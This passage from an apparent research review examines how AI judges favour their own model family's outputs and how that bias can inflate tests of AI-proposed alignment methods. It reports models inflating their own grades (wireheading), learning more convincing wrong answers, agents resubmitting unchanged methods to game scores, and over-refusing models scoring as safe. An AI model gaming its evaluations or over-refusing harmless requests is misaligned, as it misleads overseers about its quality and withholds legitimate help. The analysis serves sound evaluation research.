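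The correct translation of one sentence begins "We now have 4-month-old mice that are non-diabetic". GPT-4's translation described four rats without diabetes that had developed diabetes. A human rater and GPT-4 both scored it −11. After two revisions, the translation still said rats, and GPT-4 had mainly replaced "At this point" with "Presently" and "added" with "elaborated". The human score was still −11, but GPT-4 now gave its own translation a perfect 0.

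The researchers compared each model's marks for 50 Yoruba texts with a human rater's, before the first revision and after the tenth. The bias rose from 8.1 to 14.6 points for GPT-4, from 9.6 to 17.6 for Gemini, and from 19.6 to 21.9 for GPT-3.5. The human rater saw no measurable improvement in any of the translations.

The bias can grow without favouritism, because the procedure keeps whichever version got the highest mark and so tends to keep versions that the judge overrated by accident. Suppose eleven drafts are equally good and the judge's marks contain random errors with a standard deviation of 4 points. The highest mark will be about 6 points too high on average, close to the rise for GPT-4. An unrelated judge making the same kind of errors would inflate the marks just as much. To isolate self-preference, one would have to rerun the loop with an outside judge choosing the revisions,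 then compare the two runs.

The loop did help on a task that a program could check, writing a text that included about 30 given concepts. GPT-3.5's share of complete texts rose from about 2% to 20% by the fifth round and then levelled off, while the model's own estimate of its progress exceeded the real gain. All these models are long out of date, but later work has found similar gaps when the verdicts are used for training.

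### Training on its own verdicts

In self-rewarding training, a model writes several answers to each prompt, scores them itself, and learns to prefer the answer it scored highest over the one it scored lowest. The improved model then starts another round. The hope is that a model can judge an answer better than it can write one.

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) offers theoretical guarantees for a version where the reward is the log probability that the model gives its own answer. In the earlier example, "Drink plenty of water" had a probability of 1/16 and "Keep yourself well hydrated" 1/256, so their rewards would be −2.8 and −5.5. Training would make the first phrase even more likely, although both give the same advice. This works well if the model's most probable answers are usually its best ones, but when the most probable answer is a mistake, training reinforces it.

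*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) examines an extreme case, in which the model grades its own answer from 0 to 1 and receives that grade as its reward. A model that honestly gives its answer 0.6 gets less reward than one that writes 1 for nonsense. Inflating grades therefore earns more than honest grading unless the model's answers are all perfect. The experiments found inflated grades.

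Sometimes the loop instead makes the preferred and rejected answers so alike that the model can learn little from choosing between them. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), the gap between their scores shrank ninefold over successive rounds for Llama 3.1 8B.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) gives the clearest evidence that a judge's approval can rise without any improvement in quality. It trained Qwen3 models on school mathematics problems using their own verdicts, without an answer key. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at 20%. The models had learned to write more plausible wrong answers. Accuracy was so low because the experiment suppressed the models' reasoning, so these figures are a poor guide to how large the gap would be in models that can work through a problem first.

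Zhou also found that judges from the Llama and Gemma families accepted many of the wrong answers that fooled Qwen. A panel that required all three families to agree still accepted 55% of them, and training against the panel's verdicts didn't solve the problem. This looks less like self-preference than like a weakness all these judges share, which is that they can tell whether an answer is plausible more easily than whether it is right.

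*Never Stop Thinking* (2026), a study of agents that think and speak continuously, first found that a base model and six variants trained on a judge's rewards all scored higher in the continuous mode, by up to 8.4%. The advantage didn't hold up under a judge from another family, and hiding the agents' written reasoning from the original judge removed most of it for six of the seven models. The study concludes that the judge had mostly rewarded visible reasoning and familiar style. The trained variants also spoke less than they should have, which the judge's scores didn't reflect.

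In *Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (2026), by contrast, gains from training on a judge's scores persisted when judges not used in training scored the answers. The gains therefore did not come from a trick that works on only one judge. But open-ended questions have no answer key, so the gains might still reflect preferences that the judges share.

A check against reality can settle such cases. The results in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* would have looked like a success if other judges had been the only test. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026) compared a model trained on a strong AI judge's rewards with one trained on the results of running the code. Both models produced many invalid programs while their judge-based scores stayed high. A judge's blind spot can therefore hide problems even when no judge took part in the training, as it did with the second model.

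A model may also improve least when trained on labels from its closest relatives. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels from smaller ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. The larger models improved more when the two had made different mistakes before training, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and improvement. The correlation was still −0.35 after accounting for the accuracy gap between the two models. When a model trains on its own labels, there is no such difference in mistakes.

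More accurate self-judging doesn't reliably fix this. *S3Gym* (2026), a test of agents that learn from their own trials, found that models could often tell whether an action was useful but misjudged how useful it was. Models whose verdicts agreed more often with the environment's did not improve more over time. If anything, they improved slightly less (correlation −0.23).

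## Which corrections reduce the bias, and by how much?

Making a model more accurate at judging its own output doesn't reliably remove the bias, so most corrections bring in other judges or change how the verdicts are used. Among the easy measures, hiding the authors' names leaves nearly all of the bias in place, and asking the judge to reason first has inconsistent effects. The most common correction replaces the single judge with a panel.

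### Panels of judges from several families

In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) pooled the verdicts of several smaller models from different families, instead of relying on one large model such as GPT-4, as most evaluations did at the time. Across six datasets, the panel did better than a single large judge, showed less bias towards its members' own answers and cost less than a seventh as much.

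If five judges each wrongly pass 10% of failed criteria, independently of one another, a majority vote wrongly passes only about 0.9%. If one judge instead passes 38% of its own failures, as GPT-5 did on programming problems, its vote changes the outcome only when the other four split two against two, which happens about 5% of the time. The panel therefore passes about 2.2% of that model's failures. The excess is 1.4 percentage points, compared with 28 if the judge worked alone. The panel still passes that model's failures at 2.6 times the rate it passes others, because it makes so few mistakes overall.

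Pombal and colleagues tested a panel of five judges, each from a different model family. They recalculated the overestimation ratio for each judge's answers, using the panel's majority verdict instead of that judge's own.

| Panel member | IFEval, judge alone | IFEval, panel | LiveCodeBench, judge alone | LiveCodeBench, panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 1.10 | 20.15 | 4.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.78 | 1.29 |
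| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 0.97 | 1.34 | 0.48 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 | 1.08 | 1.03 | 0.41 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.30 | 1.19 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

On the programming problems, the ratio fell significantly for every member except Qwen. On IFEval, most ratios fell slightly, but no single change was significant. The very low ratios for Llama and Gemma don't necessarily mean the panel was biased against them, since the panel may have caught more of their bugs.

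GPT-5's remaining ratio of 4.18 has several possible sources. GPT-5 still had a vote, and its bugs may be hard for any judge to spot. The five judges also shared some mistakes. For the criteria that every generator had failed, their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.31 on IFEval and 0.15 on LiveCodeBench.

Pombal and colleagues' analysis doesn't support their conclusion that good judges matter most in a panel and family diversity matters less. They took all 2,497 possible panels of two to six judges and fitted a regression to the average of the members' individual ratios, which doesn't take the panel's vote into account. The regression also links higher accuracy to higher ratios. On LiveCodeBench, panels whose members were 10 percentage points more accurate had an average individual ratio about 1.8 higher, probably in large part because GPT-5 is both very accurate and very biased on that benchmark.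 Accurate judges may well make better panels, but testing this would require computing the ratio from each panel's majority vote, which the researchers could do with the verdicts they already have.

In one study, dropping the criteria on which judges disagreed most reduced self-preference on IFEval. This filter can't remove mistakes that all the judges make, because they agree on those.

Organisers can go further and exclude a judge from scoring answers by its own family. This removes the judge's favouritism, but different models are then scored by different panels. Suppose four judges give every answer 8 and a strict fifth judge gives every answer 6. Most models average 7.6, while the strict judge's own model doesn't receive the 6 and averages 8. The organisers would have to correct for strictness first, or exclude any judge related to a candidate from the whole test.

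### Why more judges add so little

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how many mistakes judges share. Nine judges from seven families read pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority label from 100 people counted as correct. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, so by the formula for independent votes given earlier, the panel was worth

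9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent judges

Five judges were equivalent to 1.96 independent judges. With the same correlation, adding more judges could never raise this above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

The panel of nine judges labelled 72.0% of the main dataset correctly. A simulation with the same individual error rates but independent votes reached about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, while independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. Better weighting of the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and the simulation, even when the weights came from the correct answers.

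Some of these shared errors may come from the judges defining "contradiction" more strictly than people do, since in about half of their mistakes on the 51 items they saw a contradiction where most people didn't. But judges share errors on other tasks too. Kohli's panel was equivalent to 2.0 independent judges on a test of pairwise preferences. Hossain and colleagues found that ten open judges were equivalent to 3.4 and 2.9 independent judges on two other preference datasets, so even a unanimous verdict from those ten is only as informative as one from three or four independent judges.

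Repeating the question to a single judge helps even less. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), the errors of repeated votes from one Qwen3 model had correlations between 0.944 and 0.972. At a correlation of 0.95, five votes give about as much information as 1.04 independent votes.

These figures measure accuracy, and a panel can remove favouritism without improving accuracy much. If only GPT-5 overrates GPT-5's answers, the other members can outvote it, even if they share many other mistakes. Voting fails when the bias comes from habits or mistakes that several members share with the model they are grading.

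Kohli also found that the best single judge matched or beat the panel on all three collections of sentence pairs. On one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 84.2% right and the panel 77.7%. This isn't a good reason to go back to a single judge, because the best judge on the main dataset was Qwen3 32B, and a developer without reference verdicts wouldn't know which one to choose. The best judge might also be related to one of the models being tested.

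### An auditor from another family

A second model can audit the judge's work instead of voting. In *Chain-of-Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) gave the auditor the question and the judge's full reasoning and answer, and had it make the final decision. The auditor's instructions didn't mention bias. The researchers expected an auditor from another model family to question reasoning that one from the judge's own family would accept.

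The study used Qwen2.5 72B as the judge and inserted cues into the questions, such as a claim that most people chose option B, that experts recommend it, or that the user thinks it is right. An irrelevant remark about option B served as a distraction. Each bias had 200 factual questions with known answers. The study did not test self-preference.

| Auditor | Majority opinion | Expert opinion | Distraction | User's opinion |
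|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.7% | 82.8% | 94.0% | 64.0% |
| GLM-5 | – | – | – | 89.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 40.0% | 50.0% | – | – |

The table shows accuracy after the audit for the results that Wang and colleagues highlight. When it answered alone, Kimi K2.5 resisted the majority and expert cues better than the other models, with 87.5% and 82.0% correct, but it was a poor auditor of Qwen. GPT-4o was the best auditor for three of the biases, but when the question included the user's opinion, accuracy after its audit was slightly below the 65.5% the judge scored unaided.

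Choosing the auditor to suit each bias gave 88.4% accuracy across the four biases, compared with 82.4% when GPT-4o was the only auditor and 80.5% with no audit. To choose, the researchers needed to know which bias was present and to have questions with known answers for comparing auditors.

The evidence that the auditor should come from another family is weak. The only same-family chain listed began with Qwen2.5 7B, while the cross-family chains began with the much stronger 72B model, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the auditor's family from that of the first judge's quality.

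The gains may not carry over to self-preference either. An auditor can discount a cue that is visible in the question, such as a stranger's opinion. But a judge that prefers its own answer usually gives ordinary reasons, such as clarity or completeness, which leave the auditor nothing obvious to discount and could even persuade it. A fair test would use pairs in which the judge prefers its own answer even though it is worse, and would compare an auditor that reads the judge's reasoning with the same model judging from scratch and with an auditor from the judge's own family.

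### Correcting the ratings afterwards

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UDA*, leave the judges alone and adjust the ratings calculated from their verdicts. They start from Elo, the rating system used in chess. After each comparison, a model's rating changes by

change = K × (result − expected result)

where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, the expected result is the chance of winning given the current ratings, and K is normally fixed, here at 32. A win between equally rated models adds 32 × (1 − 0.5) = 16 points.

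In UDA, a small neural network sets K and the result for each comparison. It takes numerical representations of the two answers and of the judge's own answer to the same question, so it can detect when one of the candidates resembles the judge's answer. The network might then set K to 10 and credit that candidate with 0.7 of a win, so the rating rises by 10 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 2 points instead of 16. The researchers trained it without human labels to bring each judge's ratings closer to the average of all ten judges.

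The network was trained on 500 prompts and tested on 100 new ones. Before correction, judges' ratings of their own model ranged from 21% below the average of the other judges to 56% above it. After correction, they ranged from 15% below to 4% above. The narrower range isn't strong evidence by itself, because the training rewarded this kind of agreement. The average judge's correlation with human ratings is better evidence, and it rose from 0.651 to 0.812.

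The plain average of the ten judges had a correlation of 0.89 with the human ratings, higher than that of the corrected individual judges. A developer who can run all ten is therefore better off averaging them. The network is useful to a developer who can run all ten during training but wants to use only one afterward. The results on new prompts cover the same ten judges, so they don't show that the method works for a judge it wasn't trained on.

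It is also unclear how much the judge's verdicts affect the corrected ratings. In Zhang and colleagues' update formula, the network's output replaces the judge's verdict, which isn't one of the network's inputs. If their code follows the formula, the judge affects the corrected ratings only through the answer it wrote.

Agreement between judges can be misleading. In one experiment, removing the judge's own answer from the network's inputs brought the judges' ratings even closer together, but the correlation with human ratings fell to 0.510, lower than with no correction.

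Moving judges towards their average can't remove a bias that they share. Suppose two judges overrate a model by 10 and 6 points. Moving each judge halfway towards their average leaves errors of 9 and 7, so the average error is still 8. If the errors had been +10 and −10, the same step would have halved both. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may reinforce a preference that most judges share, such as one for long answers.

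### Splitting the verdict into parts

Yang and colleagues change only the judge's instructions. The judge picks the better of two answers on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity in turn, and the answer that wins at least three of the five comparisons wins overall. The idea is that a familiar style can sway one overall impression more easily than five separate decisions.

The researchers tested this correction on four judges that favoured themselves: LongCat-Flash-Chat, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 3 27B. The bias fell for all four, by 31.5% on average. LongCat's fell by 69.9%, from 0.307 to about 0.09, which is still above the researchers' threshold of 0.08 for a biased judge. Because LongCat's drop was so large, the other three must have averaged a drop of only about 10% to 19%, depending on how the researchers calculated the overall figure. They had also classed Gemma 3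 12B as too weak a judge for its bias to mean much.

The bias measure can fall even if favouritism doesn't change. It counts only choices that stay the same when the order of the answers is swapped, so a judge that became less consistent would have fewer counted choices for both its own answers and outside ones. A judge that chose at random would have a bias of zero. Yang and colleagues checked that the judges could still tell clearly better answers from worse ones, but the bias measure uses pairs of nearly equal quality, where inconsistency is most likely.

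Yang and colleagues argue that scoring each answer separately lets one stylistic cue raise all five scores at once. Their remedy seems at odds with Pombal and colleagues' comparison of formats, in which judges showed the most self-preference when they saw two answers side by side. The studies used different judges, tasks and measures, so it isn't clear which format a developer should choose. Combining the approaches in a panel that marks specific criteria on one answer at a time might work best, but that is a guess.

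### Disguising the text

Replacing two words with synonyms may also reduce the bias. In an experiment by Mahbub and Feng, it made judges less likely to pick their own wrong answers. The method takes little effort and doesn't require access to the judge's internals. In a similar test on code, Mahbub and Feng rewrote programs by two Llama models in a different programming style and checked that the new versions gave the same results on every test. Both models, acting as judges, became more accurate on pairs where their own program was the worse one.

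Having the judge rewrite the rival's answer in its own words disguised the answer more thoroughly but backfired. Mahbub and Feng argue that no disguise can remove the bias completely, because a judge whose own answer is C will prefer whichever text supports C.

Rewriting an answer to disguise which model wrote it causes problems when the wording is part of what the judge should grade. Replacing two words with synonyms does little harm to an answer about a novel, but rewriting a poem changes the work being judged. If the rewriting model also corrects mistakes, the judge ends up grading some of that model's work too. A developer could have an outside judge score a sample before and after rewriting to check that the quality hasn't changed.

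### Steering the judge from inside

The most direct approach is to change the judge's activations, as *Breaking the Mirror* did when it shifted a self-preferring judge towards unbiased verdicts.

The method requires a set of verdicts already labelled as biased or unbiased, and access to the model's activations, which outside users of commercial judges don't have. Its results were unreliable when the judge was right to prefer its own answer and when it agreed with the reference without bias. This is a serious limitation because a developer using the judge on new questions doesn't know which verdicts are biased, so the correction has to work on all of them without changing the unbiased ones. Position bias also interfered with the experiments. *Breaking the Mirror* recommends that future work have judges assess one answer at a time, which would remove answer order as a source of error.

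### When nobody knows the right answer

Several of these corrections need answer keys, either to set them up or to show that they work. Pombal and colleagues could measure the bias that remained after they used a panel of judges because programs could check whether responses followed instructions and whether code worked. For HealthBench's medical conversations, they used a panel of five judges as the reference, so they could not detect any bias in the panel itself.

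A correction tuned on questions with known answers can also be the wrong one for other tasks. On factual questions, GLM-5 was the best auditor and GPT-4o slightly lowered the judge's accuracy. When Wang and colleagues repeated their test of user opinions on pairs of answers, using human preferences as the reference, GPT-4o was the best auditor. It raised accuracy from 25.5% to 53.0%, which is still little better than choosing at random.

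The methods that don't need an answer key have a related problem because they rely on other models. Zhang and colleagues trained their correction towards the average of ten models, and Yang and colleagues used two models to decide which answers were equally good. But Zhang and colleagues also checked their ratings against people's on 100 prompts. For open-ended work, a sample of blind human verdicts is still the best way to find out whether a correction has reduced the bias or only made the judges agree with each other.

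| Correction | Evidence | What remains | Needs reference verdicts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel from several families | GPT-5's ratio on code fell from 20.15 to 4.18 (Pombal and colleagues) | Mistakes the members share; no significant change on IFEval | Not to run it |
| Auditor from another family | Accuracy rose from 80.5% to 88.4% under four other biases (Wang and colleagues) | Effect on self-preference unknown | Yes, to choose the auditor |
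| Learned rating correction | Largest overrating of own model fell from 56% to 4% (Zhang and colleagues) | Biases that most judges share | No, but needs many judges for training |
| Separate choice on each criterion | Bias fell by 31.5% on average in four judges (Yang and colleagues) | About two-thirds of the bias | Not to run it |
| Replacing words with synonyms | Judges picked their own wrong answers significantly less often (Mahbub and Feng) | Preference for answers the judge agrees with | Not to run it |
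| Steering activations | Shifted biased verdicts towards unbiased ones (*Breaking the Mirror*) | Unreliable where the judge's verdict was already sound | Yes, to find the direction |

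## What does the bias do to a test of an AI-proposed training method?

A test of a training method compares a judge's scores from before and after training, so errors that affect both scores equally cancel out. Suppose a Claude agent proposes a way to make a small open model more honest. A developer trains one copy of the model with this method and leaves another untreated. A Claude judge then scores answers from both copies, and the treated copy scores higher. The method may have made the model more honest, or only made it sound more like Claude.

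The judge would be giving extra credit for relatedness, called the relatedness bonus. The treated copy becomes more closely related to the judge if it has learned from text by the judge's family. The bonus isn't self-preference in the strict sense, because the judge wrote neither copy's answers.

### What the reported gain contains

Let Q be a model's true quality, L the judge's leniency towards every model, and B the relatedness bonus. The judge's score is Q + L + B. With 0 for the untreated copy and 1 for the treated one,

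reported gain = (Q₁ + L + B₁) − (Q₀ + L + B₀) = (Q₁ − Q₀) + (B₁ − B₀)

The reported gain is the true gain plus any change in the judge's self-preference bonus between the two copies of the model. General leniency and a constant bonus don't affect the gain, because they raise both scores equally. For example, if a judge overrates both copies by 10 points, it scores them 80 and 84 when their true quality is 70 and 74, and the gain is still 4.

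A method can raise the bonus by training the model on the proposer's answers. In the *Preference Leakage* experiments, judges favoured models that had learned, even indirectly, from the judges' own answers. Training on the judge's feedback can also raise the bonus, because the model learns which answers the judge scores highly.

The bonus can also rise when the method uses neither the proposer's text nor the judge's feedback. An AI researcher that tests 150 methods and keeps the highest-scoring one will tend to pick one that the judge overrates. If real improvements account for half of the variation in scores and the bonus for the other half, about half of the winner's reported gain will come from the bonus.

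A steady bias doesn't always cancel out when two models are compared. Suppose a judge marks criteria as met or not met, and wrongly passes 38% of the failures, as GPT-5 did with its own programs. A model that truly meets 60% of the criteria scores 75.2%, and one that meets 70% scores 81.4%. The measured gain is 6.2 points instead of 10, because the better model has fewer failures that the judge can wrongly pass. But if the model stays at 70% and training raises the share of failures the judge wrongly passes from 20% to 38%, the score rises 5.4 points, from 76% to 81.4%, with no real improvement.

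### A false gain that an outside judge exposes

Suppose the method from the opening example doesn't work, but its training data came from Claude. A judge from another family scores the same answers.

| | Untreated copy | Treated copy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| Own-family judge | 73 | 78 | +5 |
| Outside judge | 70 | 70 | 0 |

The own-family judge's score rose from 73 to 78, while the outside judge's score stayed at 70. The own-family judge's bonus therefore grew from 3 to 8 points, so the judge's reported gain of 5 is false. The change in the bonus is the own-family judge's gain minus the outside judge's gain: (78 − 73) − (70 − 70) = 5.

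Measuring the judge's bias only before training wouldn't have helped. The developer would have found a bonus of 3 points, subtracted it from both scores, and got 70 and 75, leaving the false gain unchanged.

In a real test, the developer doesn't know the true quality of the answers, and the Claude judge may have detected an improvement that the outside judge missed. The judges' disagreement is a reason to check the answers some other way before believing the gain.

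### A fault that neither judge notices

Now suppose the method makes the model worse. The treated copy sometimes invents a source for a true claim, and neither judge checks sources.

| | Untreated copy | Treated copy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 70 | 60 | −10 |
| Own-family judge | 73 | 73 | 0 |
| Outside judge | 70 | 70 | 0 |

The judges' scores all show no change, and the own-family judge's bonus is 3 points before and after. No check detects favouritism, even though quality has fallen by 10 points.

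To see why, add a term E for errors that both judges make:

own-family judge's gain = (Q₁ − Q₀) + (B₁ − B₀) + (E₁ − E₀)

outside judge's gain = (Q₁ − Q₀) + (E₁ − E₀)

Subtracting the second line from the first cancels the shared error and leaves only the change in the bonus. In this example, the shared error hides the fault because E has risen by 10 points, exactly offsetting the fall in Q.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes the same danger on a larger scale. It argues that AI systems doing safety research could produce convincing results that contain critical errors neither they nor the human researchers notice, even if no system is trying to sabotage the work. The developers would then be confident in a model that isn't safe.

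For example, a model that refuses nearly everything will seem very safe to a judge from any family if the judge looks only for harmful content. In one experiment with Claude agents, described below, training methods that a separate check rejected for over-refusal had closed 80.1% of the gap to a perfect score on a test of harmful requests, compared with 28.6% for methods that passed the check. Some of the trained models complied with as few as 6% of harmless requests.

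### What a low bias score can show

A low self-preference score doesn't rule out circular evaluation, because the judges can make the same mistake, as they do with the invented sources. The score also measures only how the judge treats the models in that test, so it may not hold for a model that has since been trained on the judge's output.

When a judge has a high self-preference score, a pass loses more credibility than a fail. If the judge adds a bonus and the model still falls short of the required mark, its true quality must be even lower. A model that just clears the mark may have passed only because of the bonus.

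Suppose half of all proposed methods work, and a fair judge passes 90% of the methods that work and 10% of those that don't. Then 90% of its passes and 90% of its fails are correct. If a judge that favours the proposer's family passes 97% of the methods that work and 40% of those that don't, 71% of its passes and 95% of its fails are correct.

This reasoning assumes that favouritism can only raise the score. Some judges score their own family lower, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in the comparison by Yang and colleagues, and with such a judge a fail is less reliable than a pass. Training can also make a model from the judge's family sound less like that family. In a before-and-after test, the judge's bonus is then smaller after training, and a method that works may appear to do nothing.

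### Claude agents that train other developers' models

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner published a large test of AI-proposed training methods, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog. Their revised paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), makes more cautious claims. This is a different team from the two led by other Chens in earlier sections.

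Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. They read the research literature, proposed a method, trained a small model for about half an hour, saw its scores and tried again. These models had 2 to 7 billion parameters and came from the Qwen, Phi, Llama, Gemma and Olmo families.

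This design limits the relatedness bonus in two ways. The trained models weren't Claude models, and the rules prohibited training data written by the agent or by any larger model. Most methods trained the small model on its own answers, filtered or rearranged. But in 94% of the methods, the agents also used templates or programs to build the data, so some Claude wording could still get into the data. The winning method for deception, for instance, taught the model to open its corrections with a fixed three-to-five-word phrase that the agent had chosen.

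The outside checks differed a great deal from one part of the study to another:

| What needed judging | Who or what judged it | Main check |
|---|---|---|
| Scores during the search | Fixed rules, model graders or graded conversations, depending on the benchmark | A separate benchmark that the agents never saw |
| Loss of general ability | Programs that compare answers with a key or test a written instruction | The untreated model's score |
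| Behaviour in simulated conversations | Claude Sonnet 4.6, which also ran the conversations | None from another family |
| Novelty of the ideas | Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 | A web search for earlier work |
| Rule-breaking by the agents | Claude Opus 4.8 before training; Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 afterwards | None from another family |

The unseen benchmark is the strongest check, and the top method for each of the ten problems beat the untreated model on it. Such a check is necessary because a method can improve one benchmark and nothing else. Chen and colleagues had agents optimize for a single prompt injection benchmark. In prompt injection, a model obeys instructions hidden in the data it reads. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap to a perfect score on that benchmark, but 2.0% and −11.9% on two related ones, making the model worse on the second.

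The simulated conversations used Petri, an open-source tool in which one model plays a user who tries to provoke bad behaviour and another scores the result from 1 (safe) to 10. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did both jobs. If it favoured Claude-like behaviour when scoring, that could have contributed to the reported improvement.

The deception results suggest that the bias contributed little to the method's gain. On the benchmarks, the winning method closed 82% of the gap to a perfect score. On Petri, the score fell from about 7.5 to 5.7, only 28% of the distance to the safest mark. If the Claude judge had been rewarding the method for a Claude-like style, the larger gain would probably have been on Petri. But the two tests differ in difficulty and in the situations they cover, so this is only weak evidence.

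The checks on general ability didn't depend on a judge's taste, but they were coarse. On IFEval, where a program checks whether a model followed written instructions, scores fell for all ten winning methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. All ten still passed, because the test used 200 prompts and would only reject a method after a drop of roughly 11 to 13 points. The original post claimed that the methods preserved general ability, and Anthropic's summary said they worked "without degrading capabilities". The revised paper says that they largely preserved it. Fixing this problem required a larger sample or a stricter limit, which an outside judge couldn't have provided.

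Claude models also enforced the rules. One read each method's code before training, and others searched the agents' records afterwards. They found cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". The count includes only the cheating that Claude recognised in Claude's own work. People or a model from another family could read a random sample of the unflagged records to estimate how much the search missed.

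### Claude rates the novelty of Claude's ideas

The same study also collected 30 ideas from 28 human safety researchers, and Claude models rated the novelty of both those ideas and the agents' methods. The judges were therefore directly comparing their own model family's work with humans' work, on a question that has no answer key.

The ratings show no obvious favouritism. On a 100-point scale, the winning Claude method for sycophancy scored 39 and the human ideas 36. For power seeking, the scores were 42 and 41. A large bias towards Claude's ideas would have produced wider gaps, unless the human ideas were considerably more novel. The researchers could also use AI assistants to write up their ideas, so their write-ups may not have read very differently from Claude's.

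The researchers then ran the search again and allowed a method through only if Claude Sonnet 5 rated it as sufficiently surprising. Agents could resubmit without limit. The novelty ratings of the winning methods rose to 64 and 66, far above those of the human ideas. But Sonnet 5 was both the filter and one of the raters, so the process selected for methods that Sonnet 5 rates as novel. Some of the increase may reflect real novelty, and some may reflect Sonnet 5's particular preferences. The judges had to search the web and name the closest earlier papers, which limits how much those preferences could raise the ratings. Scores from an outside judge that had no part in the filtering would help to separate real novelty from Sonnet 5's preferences.

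On Petri, the method rated more novel did much better against power seeking but worse against sycophancy, so a higher novelty rating didn't reliably indicate a better method.

### Claude trains a Claude model

In another experiment in the study, Claude Sonnet 5 proposed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet been through most of Anthropic's safety training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one used about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the safety gap on Petri, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8.

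The proposer and the model in training were both Claude models. Chen and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge for their Petri audits and don't name a different judge for this experiment. If Sonnet 4.6 was also the judge here, Claude models filled all three roles.

That isn't necessarily a problem, because the early version was already a Claude model. The judge may have given it much the same bonus before and after training, and an equal bonus would cancel out when the two scores are compared. The examples came from simple templates and public datasets, which also makes a large increase in the bonus less likely.

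The bigger concern is selection. In the main experiments, the researchers used Petri only after the search was over. Here, the agent worked to improve the Petri score, and the 65% is the winning solution's score on the same test used to select it. The best of 50 equally good solutions would score about 2.2 standard deviations above their average by luck or by appealing to the judge. The researchers rejected solutions that made the model refuse more harmless requests or more likely to notice that it was being tested. But the 65% would be more convincing if a judge from another family had confirmed it on new conversations.

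### An index of AI research rated by AI

In September 2026, Anthropic published a measure of how much of its AI research Claude does. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the measure draws on Slack messages and other internal records and uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works without people). At AL3, AI "collaborates" under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. The share of work at AL4 rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, and more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above.

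Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, as its post on the index notes. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges both the risk of having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method.

The index doesn't test a training method, but the same arithmetic applies because it also compares two scores over time. If the rating model wrongly promoted one in ten "collaborates" tasks to "leads", a true "leads" share of 19% in August would be measured as 26%.

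However, a constant error can't explain the rise. If half of the work in February had been at the "collaborates" level, the same rate of wrong promotions would have put about 5% of all work at "leads", but the reported figure was under 1%. A large false increase would require the rating model to have become more generous between February and August. This could have happened if Anthropic switched to a newer Claude model as the rater, or if the August records described Claude's work more confidently.

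A simple check would be to have one fixed model, preferably from another developer, rate the records from both months. The people who supervised the tasks could also rate a random sample. In *AI is now building AI*, Raj says Anthropic plans to bring in independent evaluators to monitor key metrics, and they could provide such a check.

### When the original authors did the grading

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used human experts as the outside judges. The study took the central questions from two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One question was about the personas that language models can adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a table of data no longer resembles the data a model was built to handle. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and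 $3,000 of model use to answer each question and write a paper. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results.

They gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both of which mean rejection. The agents had done all the engineering but had drawn broad conclusions from small or hand-picked datasets.

The agents also had a subagent review their drafts, giving it only the finished paper and a conference review form. Over fifteen rounds of revision, it never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the same criticisms as the human experts, but it mostly gave a "Weak Reject" where they rejected the papers outright. It also listed the fatal flaws alongside minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again.

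These reviews fit the idea that a related judge is more trustworthy when it fails a work than when it passes one. Even the agent's own subagent rejected the work, and the experts judged it more harshly. We can't tell from the reviews whether the subagent favoured its own family, because it may be equally lenient with human papers. We also can't tell whether it is a good judge, because both papers were poor and, as Kirgis and colleagues point out, a reviewer that rejects everything would have given the same verdicts.

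Outside judges aren't always stricter. One of three external reviewing tools, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts. The agents gave that recommendation too much weight and cited it in their final reports. A developer who keeps seeking second opinions until one is favourable has the same selection problem as an agent that tries 150 methods.

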